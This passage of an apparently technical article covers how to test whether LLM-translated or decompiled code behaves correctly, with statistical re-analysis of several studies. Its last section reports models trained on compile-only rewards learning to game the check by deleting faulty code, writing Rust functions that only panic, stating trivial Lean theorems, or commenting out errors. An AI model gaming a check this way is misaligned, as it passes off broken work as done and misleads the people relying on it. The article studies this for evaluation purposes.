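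The reference program may contain a bug, and a translation that copies the bug will pass. In one library that Hassnain tested, the Rust is right and the C is wrong, but Hassnain still counts the difference as a defect because the translation should preserve the C's behaviour. McKeeman suggests taking a majority vote when testers have several independent versions, but models trained on similar code may well make the same mistake.

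### Metamorphic testing

When no reference exists, or the outputs can't be compared directly because the program makes random choices, testers can use metamorphic testing, which compares several runs of the same program. The tester looks for a relation that correct outputs must satisfy, even if nobody knows what the outputs should be. Barr and colleagues give the example of the exponential function. Since eᵃ × e⁻ᵃ = 1, a program's results for 0.3 and −0.3 should multiply to 1, allowing for rounding.

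The relation can also be an inequality. For example, a search for pages matching either of two terms should return at least as many results as a search for one of them. For programs that make random choices, testers can compare statistics over many runs.

These checks cover only part of the behaviour. A program that returns 1 for every input passes the exponential test, and so does one that calculates 2ᵃ.

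Ludwig and colleagues apply the idea to the translator itself. They change a program in ways that don't affect its behaviour, such as adding unused variables or misleading comments, and ask a model to translate the variants. Every translation should behave like the original. One of the programs simulates neurons, which need time to recover after firing. The researchers' tool added two unused variables just above the line that counts down the recovery time. The model deleted the countdown along with the unused variables.

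That translation matched the original on three test inputs from the developers but failed on two that the researchers' tool generated. In both failures, the two programs' outputs rounded to 0.000 and 0.001. The tolerance was 0.001, so a slightly looser one would have hidden the bug.

### How many errors escape

Suppose a program gives the wrong output on a fraction e of inputs, and the tester draws k inputs independently at random. The chance that none of them reveals the error is

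```
P(missed) = (1 − e)^k
```

A program that is wrong on one input in 100 has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of passing 100 random tests. The tester needs 299 random inputs to bring that chance below 5%. If a program passes 100 random tests, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that it fails on less than about 3% of inputs.

The formula holds only if the test inputs come from the same distribution that defines e. Ten independent draws from the generated inputs for `decode6` would have missed SK2Decompile's error 2.8% of the time (0.7¹⁰). The ten supplied tests missed it because none of their inputs fell in the last band.

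Running more tests doesn't make up for this kind of omission. Hassnain describes a translated compression program whose developers reported that it passed a million random inputs, each at least 10 characters long. Given an empty input, it writes nothing, whereas the original writes a final block of data. Testing boundary values is useful for the same reason. If a function fails on a single value of a 32-bit integer, a million random inputs have only about a 1 in 4,300 chance of including it, but one boundary test finds the error if that value is the largest.

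More testing can reveal new differences but can't rule out a genuine one already found. The share of programs that match on every tested input is therefore an upper bound on the share that match on all valid inputs, as Liu and colleagues note about their own results. This assumes that the tester has excluded false differences.

The bound may be looser for one generator than for another. Suppose two generators each write 20 wrong programs. The first generator's wrong programs fail on half of all inputs, and the second's fail on 1%. With 100 random inputs per program, the tester will almost certainly catch all 20 of the first generator's wrong programs but only about 13 of the second's. The second generator then appears to have written about seven more correct programs, although both wrote the same number of wrong ones. If optimising for compilation replaced errors that affect many inputs with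 errors that affect few, weak testing could show an improvement that did not exist.

### Testing the tests

Testers can't measure e for a bug they haven't found, but they can plant bugs and count how many the harness catches. In this method, called mutation analysis, the tester takes a translation that agrees with the original, makes one small change, such as replacing `<` with `<=` or adding one to a constant, and runs the harness again. Hassnain's harnesses caught between 20% and 91% of such changes, depending on the system. In the system with the lowest figure, many of the missed bugs were in code that the test inputs never ran.

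The score is only a rough guide to how many real bugs a harness would catch. Some changes don't affect behaviour, so no test can catch them, and they lower the score unfairly. For instance, replacing `i < 10` with `i != 10` usually has no effect in a loop that counts up from zero in steps of one. Models also make mistakes other than changing an operator, such as dropping a line or ignoring an argument, and these may be easier or harder to catch. If a harness catches half of the planted bugs, the tester can't estimate the total number of real bugs by doubling the number found.

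### Symbolic and formal comparison

Symbolic execution runs a program with unknowns in place of actual inputs. For each path through the code, it records the condition for taking that path and a formula for the output. A solver, which finds values that satisfy a set of formulas, then searches for an input on which the two versions differ. For the Python function `half` and its first Rust translation, the solver might find −1, for which Python returns −1 and Rust returns 0.

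In *Revisiting Re-executability*, Hu, Wang and Leach (2026) tried symbolic comparison and fuzzing on decompiled functions that had already passed ten tests. Symbolic comparison found differences in 4.5% of the functions and fuzzing in 2.4%. They counted a difference only if it also appeared when they ran both programs on the input.

One example is a function that rejects requests running past the end of a memory buffer. The decompiled version adds the starting position to the length using 32-bit numbers. If the sum is 2³², it wraps around to zero, and the function accepts a request it should reject. A solver can work out from the code which starting positions and lengths cause this, whereas random testing can find them only by luck.

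An analysis that covers every path and finds no difference is stronger evidence than a set of passing tests. Hu and colleagues got this result, along with passes on all ten tests, for 56.5% of their tasks. Many other analyses ran out of time, including those for 28.1% of tasks on one of the two benchmarks. The number of paths can double with each branch, so 20 branches in a row can produce more than a million. A completed analysis also has limits, because it assumes buffers of limited size and uses simplified models of external functions.

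Bai and Palit compare the structure of the formulas instead of using a solver to check whether they are equivalent. This can raise false alarms, because equivalent formulas, such as `x + x` and `2 * x`, can have different structures. On the two libraries where they measured precision, 85.7% and 88.2% of the reported differences were real errors. Analysing one model's translations took 5 to 15 hours per library on eight processor cores.

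*Towards Differential Program Analysis* (2003) notes that finding an input on which two programs differ is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can always solve the problem. When there are few possible inputs, a tester can try them all. Kästner did this for small test cases with up to ten yes-or-no settings, which have at most 1,024 combinations. But a function of two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take almost 600 years.

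Formal checks can also contain mistakes. Hassnain examined a translator whose verification code ran the Rust code on the fixed number 12 but the reference on 0 or 1. It also never reached the line that should have compared the results, so the verifier reported success even for wrong translations. The developers could have discovered this by planting a bug and seeing the verifier accept it.

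## A paired test of whether compile gains hid losses

Once differential tests have judged every program, a developer can compare two generators task by task and count the semantic regressions. Zhou and colleagues did this for their C-to-Rust translations. Their method raised the compile-pass rate by almost ten points, and they wanted to know whether it had made behaviour worse, for example by filling functions with stubs that compile but do the wrong thing. They concluded that it had not. Their data illustrate paired testing well, but support a weaker conclusion than theirs.

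### Checking the code while the model writes it

The method, Decoding Time Verification (DTV), runs the Rust compiler after every statement, block and function. An unfinished program would not compile, so DTV first closes any open brackets. It ignores some errors that later code may resolve, such as a call to a function that the model has not written yet. If there are no other errors, it saves the code as a checkpoint and the model continues.

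If the check fails, the software deletes the last statement, and the model tries again with the error message included. If the same error persists, the software deletes the whole enclosing block, or the function if no block is open. If the error remains after too many retries, the attempt ends and the model starts a new one. In one program, the compiler rejected a second assignment to a variable called `sold` because an earlier line had declared it unchangeable. Three rewrites of the last statement failed because the mistake was earlier in the code. The software then deleted the block, and the model's new version compiled.

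The baseline is ordinary repair, in which the compiler checks only complete programs. In the main experiment, both methods used Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and could generate at most 16 tokens for each token of C source. With DTV, the compiler ran about 209 times per program during generation. The model made an average of 3.1 complete attempts with DTV and 5.5 with the baseline.

The experiment therefore compares strong compiler steering with weaker steering. It can't show how compiler feedback as a whole affects correctness, because that would require a baseline with no feedback.

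The 300 C programs came from CodeNet, a collection of solutions to programming-contest problems, and half had 46 lines or fewer. Zhou and colleagues generated the test inputs by fuzzing, and these covered 93.4% of a program's lines on average. A finished translation counted as fully successful if it compiled and matched the C program on every input.

| | Baseline | DTV | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
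| Compiles | 217 (72.3%) | 246 (82.0%) | +29 |
| Compiles and passes every test | 28 (9.3%) | 25 (8.3%) | −3 |
| Compiles but fails a test | 189 (63.0%) | 221 (73.7%) | +32 |

With DTV, 29 more programs compiled and three fewer were correct. The gap between the compile rate and the correctness rate grew from 63.0 to 73.7 percentage points. If the 29 extra programs had been correct as often as the baseline's compiling programs, about four more programs would have been correct. But a difference of three programs in 300 could easily be due to chance.

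### McNemar's test

To judge that, we need to compare the two methods on the same tasks. Zhou and colleagues report 11 tasks that only the baseline got right and eight that only DTV got right. We can work out from the totals how many tasks both got right and how many neither did.

| | DTV correct | DTV not correct |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline correct | 17 | 11 |
| Baseline not correct | 8 | 264 |

The 11 semantic regressions and eight new successes make up the 19 discordant pairs. The methods had the same result on the other 281 tasks, so those tasks provide no evidence that either method is better.

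McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, starts from the assumption that the two methods are equally good. If so, a discordant pair is as likely to be a regression as a new success, like a coin toss. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend the test for a similar problem, which is checking whether a language model has lost accuracy after engineers made it cheaper to run. With b regressions and c new successes, the test statistic is

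```
(b − c)² / (b + c) = (11 − 8)² / (11 + 8) = 9 / 19 ≈ 0.47
```

If the methods are equally good, this number exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so 0.47 is unremarkable.

The 3.84 threshold is an approximation that works best with many discordant pairs. With only 19, it is easy to calculate the exact probability of a split at least as uneven as 11 to 8. There are 524,288 possible sequences of 19 coin tosses, and 169,766 of them have at most eight heads. Just as many have at most eight tails, so

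```
p = 2 × 169,766 / 524,288 ≈ 0.648
```

This is the p-value that Zhou and colleagues report. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 65% of the time. This does not mean there is a 65% chance that the methods are equally good, which can't be calculated from these numbers alone.

The choice of variant makes little difference here. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake argue in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (2013) that the exact test is too cautious. They prefer the "mid-p" version, which gives half weight to the probability of the observed split and lowers the p-value to about 0.50. Kübler and colleagues want to detect losses, so they count only splits that favour the baseline, and their version gives 0.32. All of these p-values are far above 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

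The same test gives strong evidence that DTV's translations compile more often than the baseline's. Only DTV's translation compiled on 50 tasks, and only the baseline's compiled on 21, which gives a statistic of 11.8 and a p-value below 0.001.

With 19 discordant pairs, the exact test reaches significance only if the split is 15 to 4 or more uneven, because 14 to 5 gives a p-value of 0.064. A loss would therefore have been significant only if DTV had produced at least 11 fewer correct programs than the baseline, which is 39% of the baseline's 28.

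### Why pairing beats comparing two rates

Treating 9.3% and 8.3% as results from two separate samples would be simpler, but it would give weaker evidence. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) uses exam scores to show why. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, last year's questions may just have been easier. If both sat the same exam, the questions can't explain the ten-point difference, so it is stronger evidence that the second student is better.

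The gain in precision is easy to calculate. For n tasks, Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values*, give a formula equivalent to

```
variance of the change = [ (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² ] / n
```

With b = 11, c = 8 and n = 300, the standard error (the square root of the variance) is 1.45 points. The approximate 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured change, is −3.8 to +1.8 points.

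Treating the rates as independent gives a standard error of 2.32 points and an interval of −5.5 to +3.5. Without pairing, each method would need about 760 tasks to match the precision that pairing achieves with 300. Pairing is more precise because both methods fail on most of the same hard tasks, and the paired calculation removes this shared difficulty. Kübler and colleagues estimate that ignoring the pairing typically overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2 in their setting, so real losses look like noise.

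### Partial credit and the paired bootstrap

Full success is a strict measure, since a translation that fails one test in 50 counts the same as one that fails all 50. Zhou and colleagues therefore also calculated the share of tests that each translation passed, counting translations that didn't compile as zero. The average fell from 23.9% with the baseline to 22.4% with DTV.

McNemar's test only works on yes-or-no results, so they used a paired bootstrap for these scores. Suppose the baseline's translation of one program passes 80% of the tests. If DTV's translation passes all of them, the difference for that task is +20 points. If it doesn't compile, the difference is −80 points. The analyst calculates this for all 300 tasks, then draws 300 of them at random, allowing repeats, and averages their differences. Repeating the draw thousands of times shows how much the average would vary with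 a different sample of similar tasks. The middle 95% of the averages form the confidence interval.

The bootstrap is paired because each draw selects a task together with both of its scores. Drawing the baseline's and DTV's scores separately would bring back the noise from differences in task difficulty.

The measured change in partial credit was −1.5 points, with an interval of −5.2 to +2.3. This is no more reassuring than the result for full success, because the lower end would be a loss of more than a fifth of the baseline's average score. Partial credit is also harder to interpret, because a program that always prints 0 passes every test whose answer is 0 but is useless as a translation.

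### Comparing only the programs that compile

Conditional correctness fell from 13.0% with the baseline to 10.2% with DTV, but this does not by itself show that DTV's programs are worse, because the two percentages cover different sets of tasks. DTV got code to compile on 50 tasks where the baseline failed. Those tasks are probably harder than average, which can lower the percentage even if no translation gets worse.

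Zhou and colleagues dealt with this by comparing the methods only on the 195 tasks where both produced code that compiled. On these tasks, 12.3% of the baseline's translations and 10.8% of DTV's were fully successful (p = 0.549). The average share of tests passed was 32.8% for the baseline and 29.6% for DTV, with an interval for the difference of −7.5 to +1.1 points.

This is a fairer comparison, but it excludes every task on which DTV changed whether the code compiled. Subtracting the 195 shared tasks from the totals shows what happened on the rest:

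| Which translation compiled | Tasks | Correct with baseline | Correct with DTV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 195 | 24 | 21 |
| Only the baseline's | 21 | 4 | 0 |
| Only DTV's | 50 | 0 | 4 |
| Neither | 34 | 0 | 0 |

(The compile comparison implies 196 shared tasks instead of 195, so one program appears to have dropped out of the behavioural analysis.)

On 50 tasks, DTV turned a program that didn't compile into one that did, but only four of those programs were correct. On 21 tasks it did the reverse, and four of the programs it broke had been correct. Together, these changes produced 29 more compiling programs but no more correct ones. The overall loss of three correct programs comes entirely from the 195 shared tasks, where DTV lost seven correct programs and gained four.

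Analysing only the shared tasks would miss both the four new successes and the four regressions in which DTV's code no longer compiled. A method could stop dozens of correct programs from compiling without affecting this comparison. The shared tasks help explain why correctness changed, but a user who wants working programs should look at the result for all 300.

### Does the evidence rule out a regression?

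The interval of −3.8 to +1.8 points does not support Zhou and colleagues' claim that their paired analyses "rule out a hidden behavioral regression". The baseline succeeded on only 9.3% of tasks, so the data are compatible with DTV reducing the number of working programs by about 41% (a loss of 3.8 points) or increasing it by about 20% (a gain of 1.8 points).

The results do rule out a loss of half the baseline's successes, which would be a drop of 4.7 points and is outside the interval. DTV is therefore unlikely to have achieved its higher compile rate by replacing working code with stubs on a large scale. Elsewhere, Zhou and colleagues say more carefully that they found "no evidence" that behaviour had got worse, which is accurate.

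The stronger claim treats a non-significant result as proof of no difference. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* explains that this is a mistake because a smaller study is more likely to give a non-significant result, even though having fewer participants doesn't make the two groups more alike. If Zhou and colleagues had tested only 30 programs, they could have expected about two discordant pairs. No split of two pairs is significant, so the result would have been non-significant even if DTV were harmful.

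For their smaller experiment with 100 programs, they tell readers to treat non-significant differences as "point estimates rather than null effects". The same advice applies to the main comparison, where the best single estimate is a loss of one point.

### Non-inferiority and the margin

To show that a method does no serious harm, a researcher can use a non-inferiority test. The researcher chooses a margin, the largest loss that would be acceptable, then tests whether the data exclude anything worse. Hengelbrock and colleagues describe a study in which stroke patients receive two ward rounds on the same day, one by a neurologist at the bedside and one by video. The aim is to show that the video assessments are not worse than the bedside ones by more than a set margin. With a margin of zero, the standard test for such paired data reduces to McNemar's test.

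Under a draft of the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a new treatment is non-inferior only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies above minus the margin. DTV's interval starts at −3.8 points, so DTV fails with a margin of one, two or three points. It would pass with a margin of four, but that would mean accepting the loss of 43% of the baseline's working programs.

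The researcher has to fix the margin before seeing the data. Otherwise, anyone could see an interval that starts at −3.8 and then declare a loss of four points acceptable. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of AI decision models, uses a two-point margin that was preregistered for one comparison and kept for later ones.

*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (Patodiya, 2026) shows how a non-significant difference can still support a conclusion of non-inferiority. Patodiya compared a small code model with a larger, more heavily compressed one on 542 Python tasks. Only the small model solved 48 of the tasks, and only the larger one solved 45 (p = 0.836). The 90% interval for the small model's advantage ran from −2.4 to +3.5 points. Its lower end is above −3, so the small model is non-inferior with a margin of three points. Patodiya says the margin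 was "chosen after seeing the data", which makes this weaker evidence than if it had been fixed beforehand.

The same three-point margin would also be much too generous for DTV. Patodiya's models solved about 67% of the tasks, so a loss of three points is less than a twentieth of their successes, but it is almost a third for a baseline of 9.3%. When a baseline rarely succeeds, it makes more sense to set the margin as a share of its successes. Allowing DTV to lose at most a tenth of the baseline's successes would mean a margin of about 0.9 points.

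A low baseline also reduces what the European Medicines Agency calls "assay sensitivity", a trial's ability to detect a difference if there is one. A trial without it makes two treatments look more alike than they are, so a worse treatment is more likely to pass as non-inferior. DTV could not cause a regression on the 272 programs that the baseline failed to translate correctly. If the baseline had failed on every program, the experiment could not have detected a regression, however harmful the new method was.

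### How many tasks would be enough

The number of tasks needed depends on the loss to be detected and on how often the two methods disagree. A standard formula appears in *Evaluation of different methods for the diagnosis of primary caries lesions*, the protocol for a dental trial that compares two ways of finding tooth decay on the same teeth. Let d be the true loss and D the share of discordant pairs. For an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the 5% significance level, the formula is

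```
n = [ 1.96 × √D + 0.84 × √(D − d²) ]² / d²
```

In the DTV study, D was 19/300, or 6.3%. If D stayed the same, detecting a loss of three points would take about 550 tasks, and a loss of one point about 4,970. The required number of tasks is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the loss, so detecting a loss one-third as large takes about nine times as many.

With 300 tasks, the same approximation gives about a 54% chance of detecting a true loss of three points and about a 10% chance of detecting a loss of one point, which is the loss the data suggest DTV caused. The smallest loss that a study of this size could detect with 80% probability is about 4.1 points.

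Showing that DTV is non-inferior would take at least as many tasks. If DTV makes no difference and the researcher wants an 80% chance that the 95% interval excludes a three-point loss, the simplest calculation again gives about 550 tasks. For a one-point margin, it gives about 4,970. The dental protocol's non-inferiority calculation allows for more discordant pairs and gives about 810 and 5,750 tasks, respectively.

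Larger samples do reveal small losses. Kübler and colleagues tested a language model on 25,282 questions before and after storing some of its intermediate results at lower precision. Accuracy fell by only 0.79 points, but the p-value was about 0.00002. Liu and colleagues also found a significant loss in their comparison of decompilers.

Kübler and colleagues show that tasks on which both models always get the same result take compute to run but give no information about which model is better, and they recommend removing them. They ran the original model ten times on 12,032 questions, and its result never changed on 5,604 of them. Removing those questions nearly halved the set but kept most of the discordant pairs in later comparisons.

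A researcher studying DTV could do something similar by choosing programs that the baseline sometimes translates correctly, but would need to run the baseline on them again for the comparison. If the researcher picked programs that the baseline got right and reused those results, some of the successes would be due to luck, and DTV would appear to cause losses even if it were equally good.

### One run per task

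Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so luck can affect which tasks they get right. Zhou and colleagues used the models' default settings, which include this randomness, and ran each method once on each program. A second run of the baseline would probably get some different tasks right, so some of the 11 regressions may have nothing to do with DTV. Kübler and colleagues found that even with the randomness turned off, running the same model again changed the result on 1.3% of questions because of tiny rounding differences. Changing the hardware or software raised this to as much as 2.8%.

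McNemar's test allows for this noise, since random changes are as likely to go one way as the other when the methods are equally good. But the noise adds discordant pairs and makes a real loss harder to detect.

Running each method several times and averaging the results reduces the effect of random variation between runs. For two models that each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 tasks, Wang estimates that a difference must reach about 11 points to be significant without pairing, about eight with pairing, and two to four with both pairing and averaging.

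For DTV, nobody can tell from single runs how much of the disagreement is noise. If all of it were noise, about 17 runs of each method on the same 300 programs would be as precise as one run on 4,970 programs. But some of the disagreement probably reflects real differences between tasks, which averaging over runs doesn't remove, so using both more runs and more programs would work best.

### A second model and the ablations

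Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison on 200 of the C programs with Gemma-4-E4B, a small open-weight model from Google. This time DTV lowered the compile-pass rate, from 93.5% to 86.0%. On 19 tasks only the baseline's code compiled, and on four only DTV's did (p = 0.003). They attribute the reversal to the baseline's high pass rate, which left few failures for DTV to fix. The baseline's fresh attempts solved more of the hard cases that remained.

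Both methods produced 30 functionally correct programs out of 200 (15.0%). This tie is not very surprising, because the baseline got about one in six of its compiling programs right, so a net loss of 15 compiling programs would be expected to remove only two or three correct ones. The methods may still differ in functional success. If they disagreed as often as they did with Qwen3-4B, the 95% interval for the difference would be about 3.5 points either way, or almost a quarter of the baseline's successes.

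On the same 200 programs, Qwen3-4B's baseline was correct on 23 and DTV on 19. That leaves five correct for the baseline and six for DTV on the other 100 programs, so even the direction of the difference depends on the part of the sample.

The last set of results comes from ablations, which remove one part of a method to see what it contributes. Zhou and colleagues tested three reduced versions of DTV with Qwen3-4B on 100 programs. The last three columns compare each reduced version's full success with that of the complete method.

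| Version | Compiles | Fully correct | Only complete DTV correct | Only reduced version correct | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete DTV | 85% | 10% | – | – | – |
| No error messages during generation | 74% | 8% | 6 | 4 | 0.754 |
| Rolls back single statements only | 79% | 5% | 7 | 2 | 0.180 |
| Ends the attempt at the first error | 70% | 8% | 4 | 2 | 0.688 |

The complete method had the highest compile-pass rate and the highest functional success rate, the opposite of what one would expect if better compilation came at the expense of behaviour. The evidence is thin, though, because none of the differences in correctness is significant, and the version with the second-highest compile rate had the fewest correct programs. All three comparisons also rely on the same ten successes from a single run of complete DTV. If that run was lucky, all three reduced versions would look worse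 by comparison.

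## Experiments that train a model on the compiler's verdict

Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *CCrepairBench*, trained a small language model to repair C++ code that did not compile. When they rewarded it only for compiling, the share of its repairs that compiled rose from 63.9% to 97.0%, but the share that were genuine fixes fell from 49.9% to 0.9%.

### Repairing C++ by deleting it

The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 1.5 billion parameters, received faulty code with the compiler's error message and returned an attempted fix. Sun and colleagues used a larger language model to classify each attempt as a genuine fix, a trivial deletion of the faulty code, an excessive modification or an invalid fix. They did not run the repaired programs.

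They trained the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that the Rust, Lean and coding-agent experiments below also use. For each task, the model writes a group of answers, eight in this case. Training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. The size of the push depends on the answer's advantage:

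```
advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation
```

Suppose five of the eight repairs compile, but only two of these are genuine fixes and the other three just delete the faulty line. With a compile-only reward, all five have an advantage of +0.77 and the three that don't compile have −1.29, so training reinforces a deletion as strongly as a fix. If only genuine fixes that compile earn a reward, the two fixes have an advantage of +1.73, and the deletions have −0.58, the same as code that doesn't compile.

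The main reward in *CCrepairBench* works in roughly this second way:

```
judge score   = 0.5 if the judge calls the repair a genuine fix, otherwise 0
compile bonus = 0.5 if the judge score is above 0 and the code compiles, otherwise 0
reward        = judge score + compile bonus
```

The compile bonus is conditional, so a deletion earns nothing even if it compiles. Sun and colleagues also tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.9 for the judge's score, out of a maximum reward of 1.

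| Training | Compiles | Genuine fixes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 49.9% |
| Imitating a larger model's repairs | 75.2% | 62.1% |
| Gated reward, judge weight 0.5 | 81.9% | 70.8% |
| Judge weight 0.9 | 81.1% | 69.4% |
| Judge weight 0.1 | 33.5% | 27.6% |
| Judge weight 0 | 97.0% | 0.9% |

With a judge weight of 0, 96% of the repairs that compiled were deletions, which is about 93% of all repairs. A model can easily find this trick in code repair, because the error message usually points to the faulty line and deleting that line often removes the error. The model probably did this occasionally before training, since at least 14% of its repairs compiled without being genuine fixes, and training could then reinforce the habit.

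The formula does not quite describe the experiment with a weight of 0. If the judge's score were always 0, the compile bonus would never apply, so every repair would earn the same reward and the model would learn nothing. But the compile rate rose to 97.0%, so Sun and colleagues presumably rewarded compiling without the gate, although they don't describe that reward.

The result for a weight of 0.1 is harder to explain, because the compile rate fell to about half that of the untrained model. Under the formula, a genuine fix that compiles would still earn 1, while one that doesn't compile would earn 0.1 instead of 0.5, which should give the model more reason to make its fixes compile. Without the gate, most of the reward would be for compiling, so one would expect many deletions and a high compile rate. Training may have become unstable. Sun and colleagues offer no explanation and report only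 one result per setting, so the experiment can't show how much weight the judge needs to prevent a collapse.

The judge is also a weaker measure than running the code. Five experts classified 100 repairs, and the judge's labels had a macro F1 score of 0.602 against the experts' most common answers. Perfect agreement would score 1, and random guessing would score about 0.25 here. The experts scored 0.592 against one another, so people also found the categories hard to apply.

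Errors of this kind can't plausibly explain a fall from 49.9% to 0.9%, especially when the fault is missing code, which is easy to spot, but they make the difference between 70.8% and 69.4% uninformative. The 70.8% may also be too high, because the same judge supplied the training reward and the final score, so the model could have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. On HumanEval, where tests decide whether a program is correct, the gated training raised the model's score only from 54.9% to 56.9%, though writing a function from a description is a different task from repairing one.

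### Rust functions that only stop the program

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment*, found an even more complete collapse, and they measured it by the translated code's behaviour. They first taught Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to translate C into Rust, detect errors and repair them, using more than 82,000 examples. They then trained it further with GRPO and this reward:

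```
reward = α / (1 + number of compiler errors) + β × alignment
```

The first part depends on how many errors the compiler reports. A translation with three errors earns a quarter of the credit, one with a single error earns half, and one that compiles earns full credit. For functions with unit tests, alignment is the share of tests passed. For functions from larger projects that Feng and colleagues could not run during training, it is CodeBLEU, which measures how closely the code resembles a reference translation.

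They trained four versions with different weights and tested each on 145 functions from two open-source projects.

| Weights (α:β) | Compiles | Correct | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:0 (compiler only) | 97.9% | 0.0% | 45.9 |
| 0:1 (alignment only) | 58.6% | 39.8% | 65.8 |
| 1:1 | 60.7% | 43.5% | 65.4 |
| 1:2 | 60.8% | 40.8% | 66.5 |

The model trained only on compiler errors learned to write trivial functions, such as ones that use `panic!`, a Rust command that stops the program with an error. A translation of the earlier `half` function could look like this:

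```
fn half(n: i64) -> i64 { panic!() }
```

The first half of the line declares that the function returns an integer, but the function never returns one. Rust accepts it anyway, because a function that always stops the program can't return a value of the wrong type. The same body would compile in a function declared to return text, a list or anything else, so the model could use it on almost every task. The model also had no faulty Rust code to delete, which shows that the collapse in C++ repair was not caused only by giving it broken code.

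The translation system asks the model to compare each translation with the C original and correct any differences. This step might have caught these functions, but with the compile-only model it fixed none of them, perhaps because the collapsed model was doing the checking. The CodeBLEU scores were also a poor indicator of the failure. The compile-only model's translations scored 45.9, about 70% of the 1:1 version's score, even though none of them worked.

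Feng and colleagues conclude that the best reward balances compilation and alignment. Their results show that some alignment reward is necessary, since the 1:1 version got about 63 functions right and the compile-only version got none. They don't show that adding the compiler's verdict to the alignment reward helps, because the 1:1 version got only about five more functions right than the version trained on alignment alone. Even if it had gained five functions and lost none, which is the most favourable split, McNemar's exact test would give a p-value of 0.06.

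### Lean statements that compile but mean something else

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, a study of how well one model can monitor another's reasoning, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained models to translate theorems from ordinary language into Lean, a language for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check. The models only had to state each theorem, not prove it. Since a statement has no behaviour to test, the counterpart of correctness here is faithfulness, which requires the Lean statement to mean the same as the original.

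In the compile-only version, a statement earned a reward if Lean accepted it (there was also a reward for the layout of the answer). A language model judged whether the statement was faithful, but its judgement did not affect the reward. A model can satisfy Lean with a statement that has nothing to do with the theorem, such as:

```
theorem foo : True := trivial
```

This means only that "true" is true. In a comparison version, a statement earned the reward only if it compiled and was faithful. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Google's Gemma-4-12B-IT. The first column of figures is the sum of the other two.

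| Model and reward | Compiles | Faithful | Compiles but unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, after compile-only training | 98.7% | 13.6% | 85.1% |
| Qwen, after training on both checks | 41.3% | 34.1% | 7.2% |
| Gemma, start of compile-only training | 22.1% | 16.5% | 5.6% |
| Gemma, end of compile-only training | 93.6% | 10.4% | 83.2% |
| Gemma, after training on both checks | 26.9% | 23.2% | 3.7% |

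Gemma's compile rate more than quadrupled from its starting point, while its share of faithful statements fell by 6.1 points to 10.4%, a loss of more than a third. At the start, about three-quarters of the statements that compiled were faithful. If that had still been true at the end, about 70% of all statements would have been faithful.

Anwar and colleagues call every statement that compiles but is unfaithful a "hack", which is a little too broad. Before any training, Qwen already made mistakes such as dropping a "for all" or replacing a general number with a specific one, and 5.6% of Gemma's early statements compiled but were unfaithful. Some of the unfaithful statements at the end of training are probably also ordinary mistakes. But mistakes alone would not explain a rise to 83.2%, particularly since the same model produced so few unfaithful statements when trained on both checks.

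The collapse does not seem to depend on a single run. Anwar and colleagues averaged two runs for Qwen and three for Gemma, and Qwen's two runs differed by only a few points. The main weakness is again the use of a language model, rather than a test, to judge faithfulness.

### A coding agent that stopped improving

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, trained Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct as a coding agent to repair compile errors in large C and C++ projects. The errors came from a company's build system. A typical project had more than 1,000 source files and about 300,000 lines of code, while the necessary fix changed about three lines in one file. The agent could read and edit files, run commands and compile the project, with up to 50 steps per repair.

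When the reward depended only on whether the code compiled, the compile rate rose sharply early in training and then declined. The share of repairs that compiled and did what the developers intended stayed flat or fell slightly, both in training and on 400 separate tasks. The agent's attempts to edit by replacing a piece of text also failed more often.

Because these tasks had no tests, Li and colleagues used Kimi-K2.5, another language model, to compare each repair with the developers' fix. They checked this judge more thoroughly than Sun and colleagues checked theirs. Human reviewers assessed 400 repairs without seeing the judge's answers and agreed with it on 90%, including 89 of the 100 from the compile-only model. The judge wrongly accepted 24 repairs and wrongly rejected 16. Some of the wrongly accepted repairs hid the error message without fixing its cause.

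The audit also shows that the agent did not collapse as completely as the C++ and Rust models. For each trained model, the reviewers examined 50 repairs that the judge had accepted from the 400 separate tasks, so the judge must have accepted the compile-only model's repairs for at least 12.5% of the tasks. It had accepted the untrained model's repairs for 38.5%.

Li and colleagues attribute the poor results to shortcuts that satisfy the compiler, such as commenting out the line with the error or returning from a function early. That fits the lack of progress on real repairs, but it doesn't explain why the compile rate fell again. If the model had learned a reliable shortcut, its code should have kept compiling, as the other collapsed models' code did. It looks more like the training failed even at its own target of getting code to compile.

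A different reward worked better. It gave a repair 0 if it didn't compile, 0.5 if it compiled but didn't match the developers' intent, and 1 if it compiled and matched that intent. Together with extra scores for the agent's individual steps, it raised the share of successful repairs from 38.5% to 53.5%. But the half credit for compiling may have contributed little. Starting from the same partly trained model, Li and colleagues compared the layered reward with one that gave credit only for complete success. The success rates were 48.0% and 47.5%, a difference of two tasks out of 400.

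Adding the scores for individual steps made a clearer difference, with 36 new successes and 16 losses in a paired comparison (p ≈ 0.006). An improvement that is unlikely to be due to chance can therefore still include many semantic regressions.
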